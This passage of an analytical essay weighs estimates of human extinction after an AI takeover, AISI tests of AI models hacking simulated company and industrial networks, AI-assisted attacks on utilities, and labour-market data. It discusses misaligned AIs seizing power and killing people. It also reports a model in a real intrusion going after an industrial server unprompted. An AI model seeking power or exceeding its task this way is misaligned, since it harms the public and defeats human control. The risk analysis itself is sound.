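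Researchers know much less about the second case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe as known only in broad strokes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) no longer uses that phrase and instead lists "a lack of detailed threat modelling" among the main gaps in the evidence. That gap concerns how AI systems' abilities and tendencies will develop, which is the start of the chain of events that could lead to catastrophe. The 2026 report also says that some experts find it plausible that loss of control could end in extinction, while others don't.

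The 2026 edition says that to escape human control, AI systems would need the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to an energy grid or a financial network. In February 2026 it judged that AI agents couldn't yet work independently for long enough to escape control. It also noted that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so that judgement will have dated quickly.

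Work on catastrophic risk in general has the same weakness. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says that writers mostly describe extinction from AI vaguely and seldom explain it step by step. Chin maps six pathways to fill the gap, but defines a catastrophe as something like several million deaths, which is far short of extinction.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

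In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die "in expectation", meaning on average across the possible outcomes. That average includes the chance of literal extinction, which he puts at around 25%.

In his view, AIs with total power and no reason at all to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. For example, they might expand their factories until the waste heat boiled the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough for them to spare people.

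Such a preference could be left over from training. The AIs might also expect a reward from someone else who cares about humans, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of at least a weak motive of this kind, and a 20% chance that a weak motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, several of them might be competing in a race that none could afford to slow, or they might never get round to something so low on their list. That gives

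0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and works. He then allows for stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, and ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. That includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds two other causes of extinction.

| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
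|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including killing people to win or keep power | 5% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or transform them | 4% |

These total roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

The result depends almost entirely on the 85% estimate in the first step. A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. With that figure instead, a weak motive would save people in only about one takeover in ten, and extinction would be the usual result unless something else prevented it.

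Another critic, on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer that humanity survive but want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that by weak caring he means being willing to give up a tiny share of resources, and that people often behave this way. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The critic thought this described people reasonably well but didn't fit AI systems trained by reward.

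I know of no experiment that could settle the matter, since no existing system has ever had a galaxy to trade.

 Greenblatt himself calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and says that moderate disagreement about the numbers shouldn't change what anyone does.

He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent so drastically that they become, in effect, someone else. Some of the 25% could therefore be futures in which human bodies are still alive.

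### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that AI would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone.

One of his reasons is that people would fight back desperately if the oceans were boiling, and the AI would then either lose or decide to remove the threat for good. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind killing them afterwards.

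Levin also expects human defences to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. He counts power grids and supply chains among these defences, so losing the grid would raise the risk of extermination.

He also draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, since only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers but not others. He thinks an AI's abilities and intentions would similarly have to fall in a narrow range for it to kill about half of humanity. Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people against the value of distant galaxies, because current systems that defy people often behave erratically.

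The airliner comparison is the weakest of these, because passengers on one aeroplane all suffer much the same impact, while humanity is spread over a planet. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, but far from all of it. Levin's point about resistance is better, because it gives a reason why an AI that had killed billions might not stop there. It applies less well to an AI so powerful that the survivors couldn't threaten it, which is the case Greenblatt mostly has in mind.

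Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

The 89% makes sense if takeovers account for the first two groups, which total 37 points. Extinction or near-extinction would then follow 78% of takeovers (29 of the 37 points). If the other 22% killed half of humanity on average, expected deaths would be 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5, or 89% of humanity. Levin doesn't publish this calculation. The 78% includes the zoo outcome, in which some people survive, so it is an upper limit on his chance of literal extinction after a takeover.

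### How much of a p(doom) is extinction

Multiplying a takeover estimate by each of these estimates of extinction after takeover gives a rough chance of extinction by that route. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on how hard governments and companies work to prevent it. Christiano's takeover estimate of 22%, which Longterm Wiki also keeps separate from his views on extinction, is within that range.

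| Takeover estimate | Chance of takeover | Extinction, if 25% of takeovers cause it (Greenblatt) | Extinction or near-extinction, at 78% (Levin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, with the strongest effort to prevent it | 7% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Greenblatt, with almost no effort | 75% | 19% | 59% |

On Greenblatt's view, some people would survive in three quarters of AI takeovers. Extinction after a takeover would then account for 5.5 percentage points of Christiano's 46% total p(doom), or about an eighth. With Levin's figure, it would account for up to 17 points, more than a third. Christiano might reject the higher number, since he gave only an 11% chance of a takeover followed by the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI.

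The two views on survival differ by a factor of three, while Greenblatt's best and worst cases for takeover differ by a factor of more than ten. If his range is right, the chance of extinction depends more on whether a takeover is prevented than on what AIs would do after one.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the chance of takeover that an extinction estimate implies. Hubinger put extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said, as Axios reported, that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone who agreed with him about extinction and with Greenblatt about survival would have to put the chance of takeover above 40%. With Levin's 78% chance of extinction after a takeover, it would only need to be above 13%. The 40% figure should be higher still, because Greenblatt's estimate covers three centuries and Hubinger's covers one decade.

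These products are no more reliable than the guesses that went into them. Axios reports that Hinton, whose own range is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

### Which routes need someone to intend them

RAND found that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone was seeking it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a less comforting picture. Every event in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans fits at least one of its five categories: killing that nobody intended, or killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. The paper illustrates each category with a story.

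| Category | What happens in the story | Does anyone set out to kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | A machine economy replaces farmland with equipment for machines, and people starve | No |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a bigger attack until the war is global | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, keeping a vaccine for its staff | No |
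| Individuals | A small group rehearses an attack on humanity in simulated worlds, then carries it out | Yes |
| AI | AI systems win a war for control, then use living things, including people, as raw material | Not as a goal in itself |

Four of the five categories involve an intent to kill, but human extinction is the goal in only one story. This is because Critch and Tsimerman follow homicide law and count it as intentional if someone means to kill a few people and ends up killing nearly everyone. RAND's first requirement, an aim of causing extinction, is much narrower. Greenblatt's boiling oceans scenario would kill everyone but wouldn't meet that requirement either.

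RAND can fairly answer that most of these scenarios end before everyone is dead. The war between states kills "almost all" humans, and the company's disease kills "most". These scenarios don't explain what happens to people on remote islands, where RAND expected an attempt to fail. Only the AI scenario clearly accounts for the last survivors, and it does so after a takeover, when the AI systems have an economy that no longer needs people.

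The unintentional story matters most for the employment route because it begins with machines taking people's jobs. Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become the main producers and customers. People lose their incomes and then their political influence. Eventually land earns more from solar panels than from crops, and farming disappears in one region after another. Most of the remaining people die of hunger or pollution, and machines treat those who revolt as pests and kill them.

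People die in that story because they have lost their jobs and also the power to keep farmland, tax the machine economy or change the law, and because nobody who still has that power chooses to feed them. Even a small share of the machines' output would prevent the famine, much as a weak preference would save humanity in Greenblatt's argument. For everyone to die, that refusal would have to be worldwide and continue until the last self-sufficient farmers had lost their land.

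## Tests and incidents that bear on infrastructure failure

Forecasters on the LEAP panel most often expected a serious AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. But "infrastructure failure" can mean at least three different chains of events, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Version | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
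| Attack | People use AI to break into power, water or other systems, or an AI does so for its own ends | Tests on simulated networks, recorded intrusions |
| Error | An AI that runs a system makes a mistake, perhaps in many places at once | Large outages with ordinary technical causes |
| Dependence | Services rely on AI so heavily that switching it off does grave harm | Figures on adoption, studies of lost skills |

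The attack version has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from 2026.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and sets AI systems to break into them. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from a first look around to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

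The target network was small and weakly defended, and the model started with access to it. Nobody was on duty to stop the intrusion, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate weak route. AISI tested three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

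| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

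The lack of defenders is the most important limitation for infrastructure, since a utility's staff can disconnect an intruder they notice, though they might not notice in time. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers had typically been inside for 11 days before anyone detected them. An AI that works fast and carelessly might be easier to spot, but AISI hasn't yet measured that on Zero Energy.

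The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities. At $168 per attempt, trying to break into the office network of every one would cost about $500,000. Causing a national blackout would take more than that, because breaching an office network is only the first stage. But the number of skilled people available used to limit how many companies an attacker could target at once, and that limit is weakening.

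### From the office to the machinery

Utilities try to keep their office computers separate from their operational technology, the equipment that controls pumps, valves and circuit breakers. AISI also has a simulation that includes operational technology, called "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

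AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had solved it before, but its network was also small and undefended.

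The consultancy Booz Allen then tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, a model went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on work by the security company Kaspersky, whose researchers describe many modern attacks on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Few attacks reach the machinery, and those that do differ mainly in whether the attacker understood the plant well enough to break it. An intruder who locks operators out of a controller causes a short disruption, but one who knows which combination of settings destroys the equipment could do damage that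 takes months to repair.

That reassurance is probably temporary, because a general-purpose AI model might teach an attacker how industrial plants work.

### Attacks on real utilities

AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure operators have begun on a small scale. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation and describes it in *AI in the Breach*.

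The attacker got deep into the utility's office network, with Claude doing most of the technical work. While exploring the network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried to get in. It failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems by any other route.

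Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial attack methods but make industrial systems easier to find for intruders already inside a network. Dragos sells protection for such systems, so it has little commercial reason to play down the threat. Still, this intrusion predates Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

In August 2026 American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers, which energy, water and farming companies use to run machinery. The hackers were using AI to write their tools, but *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. These incidents are evidence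 that utilities are exposed, but not that AI was the deciding factor.

Brian Proctor, who runs a firm that tests industrial security, told Greig that such reconnaissance is the first half of an attack and that the second half is easy. Kaspersky's researchers would presumably disagree that it is easy. Both could be right at different times, if breaking a plant is hard today for people who don't understand it and becomes easy once AI can understand it for them.

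The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that in early November British officials saw a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which used new kinds of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

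Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Its users need victims to recover, or nobody would pay them. Hostile states have other motives, but they depend on world trade and would also suffer from a global collapse. So the number of attacks can rise a lot without much effect on the chance that anyone attempts a permanent, worldwide one. The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them, though it warns that they will have to invest to use it.

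### Two outages that AI did not cause

The best evidence for the error version comes from failures that had nothing to do with AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres lost systems within hours. On 28 April 2025 a rapid rise in voltage knocked out power plants one after another and blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live.

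| | CrowdStrike failure | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Common-mode: the same flaw everywhere | Cascade: each loss caused the next |
| Time to spread | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes | Seconds |
| Recovery | About 97% of affected systems within six days | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Deaths | No official total | At least eight linked to the blackout in news reports |

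The CrowdStrike failure is the closer parallel to an AI error. It hit fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but those belonged disproportionately to organisations that many people rely on. CrowdStrike found the mistake quickly. Recovery still took days because the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

In the Iberian blackout, automatic equipment cut the connection to France within seconds, which kept most of the French grid running. Engineers then restored the Iberian grid using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, describes this sequence in its official investigation. If France and Morocco had also lost power, engineers would have had only their own self-starting plants, and the restart would probably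 have been slower.

In October 2025, an automated system at Amazon's data centres in Virginia caused a cloud failure by deleting the network address of a widely used database service. The system couldn't restore the address, so staff had to step in, and full recovery took about 15 hours. It was ordinary software rather than AI, but the incident shows that an automated system can make an error that also obstructs the repair.

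### If many operators used the same model

Imagine ten grid operators, each with a 1% chance per year that its AI causes a major blackout. (The numbers are invented.) If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is as good as never. Now suppose they all use one AI model, and one failure in ten comes from a flaw in that model that affects all of them together. The chance of ten simultaneous blackouts becomes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 per year.

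Each operator would see about one failure a century in either case. A regulator could not tell the two cases apart from any single operator's safety record, so it would have to look at what the operators have in common.

A shared AI model could also be harder to fix than CrowdStrike's faulty update. The update crashed computers, so people noticed at once, and engineers could trace the problem to a single file. An AI might give slightly bad advice for months before anyone noticed, and its developer might not know which part of its training was responsible. Going back to the previous version wouldn't help if that version had the same flaw.

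Several things make total failure less likely, though. Grids in Chile and Japan face different weather and demand at any moment, so a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions probably wouldn't affect both on the same day. Circuit breakers and other protective equipment react to voltage and current regardless of what the AI advises. Operators can also install updates at different times, a precaution CrowdStrike adopted after its failure.

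### How much already depends on AI

Finance has some of the better official figures. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI. Only 2% of reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. But the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, and that concentration makes simultaneous failures possible. These figures are two years old, and AI has improved a lot since.

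Regulators don't seem to publish comparable counts for power grids, water or transport. A utility that "uses AI" may be forecasting tomorrow's demand or letting a model open valves. Without data that separate these uses, claims about how far AI already controls infrastructure are mostly guesses.

People can also come to depend on AI that doesn't make decisions itself, because they forget how to work without it. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors used AI to help them find growths during bowel examinations. When they later worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and other changes might explain part of the drop. But if grid engineers lost skills in the same way, they would become worse at taking over manually just as the grid came to rely more on the automated system.

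In 1900 a power cut was a nuisance to the few people who had electricity. Cities now can't supply water or store food for long without it, although no single decision made them so dependent. Society could come to depend on AI in the same way, so that switching it off in an emergency would also stop hospitals and food deliveries. The number of deaths would then depend on how quickly people could get the old methods working.

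### How a long power failure kills

Deaths from a power failure begin within hours. Home ventilators and oxygen machines stop, and fumes from generators run indoors poison people. Heat or cold kills others, mostly old people. Over the next few days, water pumps, sewage works and hospitals use up their backup fuel. Insulin spoils and dialysis patients go without treatment. If the failure lasted for weeks across a whole country, shops would be empty and contaminated water would spread disease. After months, farmers would run short of fuel and fertiliser.

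Records of real blackouts cover only the start of that sequence. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where power was off for little more than a day. In February 2021, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost electricity during a severe freeze, some for as long as four days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700, based on how many more people died than usual.

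Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. About half its customers still had no electricity after 100 days, and the last of them waited almost a year. The government at first reported 64 deaths. A study it commissioned from George Washington University estimated 2,975 by February 2018, and a household survey led by Harvard researchers estimated 4,645 by the end of December 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498.

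The first estimate is 0.09% of Puerto Rico's population of about 3.3 million, and the second is 0.14%. Both include people killed by the storm itself and by blocked roads, so they overstate the effect of the power failure. But they are far too low as a guide to a worldwide failure, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food, generators and repair crews from places that still had power.

### The claim that 90% would die

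The most quoted figure for a national power failure is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from the debate about electromagnetic pulse attacks, in which a nuclear explosion high above a country damages its electrical equipment. At a 2008 hearing, a congressman described a novel in which that share of the population dies. William Graham, who chaired the government's commission on such attacks, replied that the country could probably support about 30 million people as a basically rural economy.

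Graham based the estimate on history rather than on a model of who would die and when. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860. Modern survivors would have better seeds and know about germs, which should raise the number who could survive. But they would lack the horses, hand tools and practical skills of 1860, and most would start out in cities.

The Electric Power Research Institute disputed the underlying scenario in 2019. It concluded that an electromagnetic pulse could black out a region of several states, but that recovery would be similar to recovery from earlier large blackouts. Utilities fund the institute and have an interest in that conclusion, since they would have to pay for protection. Neither side studied an AI-assisted attack, which could in principle reach more places but would do less damage to equipment that software doesn't control.

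The food supply is a better basis for an estimate. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled a worldwide loss of the industry that supplies farms with fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Once stocks ran out, yields of the four main crops fell by 35% to 48%. Europe and the Americas lost the most, while much of Africa, where farmers use fewer of these supplies, lost far less. Such a fall could starve billions, especially if nobody could move food from farms to cities, but it would not end farming.

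### What it would take to reach extinction

If 90% of people everywhere died, about 820 million would survive. For a power failure to kill them too, every major grid, including those not connected to one another, would have to fail and stay off for years. Power would also have to stay off on islands and in small towns with their own hydroelectric dams. People without electricity, about 666 million in 2023 according to the World Bank and its partners, would have to die as well. Many of them buy food, medicine or fertiliser from industrial countries, so a collapse would hurt them badly, but it would not kill them all.

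Manual operation makes a years-long infrastructure failure hard to achieve. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Manual operation works only if the equipment is intact and people still know how to run it. Because few factories make large transformers, replacing one can take four years, according to a 2024 report by an American government advisory council, and those factories also need electricity.

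The reassuring view is hardest to defend if an attacker keeps destroying whatever engineers repair. Ukraine again provides some evidence. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's grid since October 2022, and by September 2024 the International Energy Agency estimated that the country had lost more than two thirds of its pre-war generating capacity. Ukrainians endured long blackouts, but the state kept functioning. Ukraine also received electricity, equipment and air defences from abroad, which would not be available if every country were under attack.

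An AI might manage what Russia hasn't, but not through software alone, because crews can disconnect a hacked controller and work the switches by hand. The AI would have to stop the crews and keep its own power on, which means meeting RAND's requirements of physical control and independence from people. An AI that could do this on every continent for years would already have weapons or machines that could kill people directly, including people who never had grid power.

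## Labour data and the effects of mass unemployment

In May 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, but the predicted layoffs have not begun. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the four-week average of new American claims for unemployment benefit was about 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record.

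Employers can also cut jobs without laying anyone off, by not replacing people who leave. Most of the evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns hiring, particularly of young people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. The table shows how employment changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

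| Group | Change in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as fast as that of their peers. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people, but young workers didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work.

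Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons. When the researchers allowed for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the difference shrank to 9 points, small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

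Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official American household survey to study June to August 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, even when they counted people who said they wanted a job but weren't searching for one.

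### Why the studies seem to disagree

Studies of the whole economy have found little effect of AI on jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. In October 2025 it found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had started before AI was widespread (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). A year later the lab still saw no clear effect on employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). In August 2025 the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, found that unemployment was rising faster among the workers least exposed to AI (EIG, *AI and Jobs*, 2025).

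These findings can all be correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in their employment therefore takes away at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.006

or 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A tracker of the whole workforce could easily miss that.

A relative fall in employment is also easy to mistake for an absolute one. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In national survey data, the result is a relative fall of roughly an eighth, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

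Unemployment is a poor measure of weak hiring, because someone who would have become a customer service agent may stay at college or work in a restaurant instead. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that fewer young people were working in occupations exposed to AI, mostly in customer service, but that their unemployment had not risen. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for people in highly exposed work than for other workers.

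The choice of measure also matters. Some researchers estimate how much of a job AI *could* do, and others track whether the employer has adopted AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) covers both, because a firm may cut hiring before it adopts the AI it expects to use.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise in *1m+ missing jobs*. It puts American white-collar employment 1.5 million below where it would be if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. But companies hired far too many office workers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion expensive, so AI may account for only part of the gap.

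### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs AI seems best suited to take over. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest quarter. It had not fallen year on year in any quarter between 2009 and the start of this decline. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots arrived.

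In the Philippines, however, employment at contact centres and related outsourcing firms grew by almost 4% in 2025, or about 60,000 workers. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports the industry association's total of 1.68 million workers.

Both could be right, since the Philippine figure covers one country and also includes back-office work such as processing claims. Work may also be moving there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that a growing total doesn't rule out displacement by AI, because the industry might have grown faster without it.

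A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is slow for an occupation this exposed, but it is still bad for the people involved. Among workers in middle-income countries who left call centres for another job, half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

### What forecasters expect

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will displace up to 9% of American workers in total. Its economists expect most of these workers to lose their jobs during recessions. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators followed this pattern, as their share of employment dropped in each of several recessions since the 1980s and never recovered. If the economists are right, the calm labour market of 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession.

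"Displaced" here means that a person loses a job, whether or not they find another. In a survey separate from its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many people would be in the workforce at all. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gathered forecasts from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

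| United States | Now | 2050, economists' best guess | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | slightly lower | 55% |
| Pessimistic (10th percentile) forecast | – | – | below 45% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* estimates that AI would cause about half of the fall from 62% to 55%, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. Most of the rest would come from an ageing population. By the same proportions, a fall to 45% would mean nearly 50 million fewer people in the workforce. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the economists' best guess for mid-century unemployment is still about 5%. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a very large loss of work might barely raise the unemployment rate.

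Other forecasts are further apart. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, counting people who stop looking for work. The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and longer-lasting (Berger (2026), *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). But he expects many workers to go through costly and unpleasant changes.

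None of these forecasts has most people out of work. Fear of that outcome therefore depends on AI progressing well beyond what economists assumed in early 2026. That isn't absurd, given how fast AI has advanced since, but the labour data don't show it yet.

### Deaths after losing a job

The best-known American evidence on whether losing a job kills people is from Pennsylvania. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce then stood at least 30% below its peak. Using federal death records up to 2006, they compared mortality among these men with that of similar men who had not been displaced in this way.

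In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly, but 20 years later it was still 10% to 15%. For a man who lost his job at 40, that would mean dying 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. Men close to retirement showed little effect.

Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether the rise in deaths could be explained by firms laying off their sickest workers. They compared whole firms, counting men who kept their jobs at shrinking employers together with those who left, and the results were consistent with the main finding. The laid-off men's long-run earnings fell by 15% to 20%, which could account for half to three quarters of the lasting rise in deaths.

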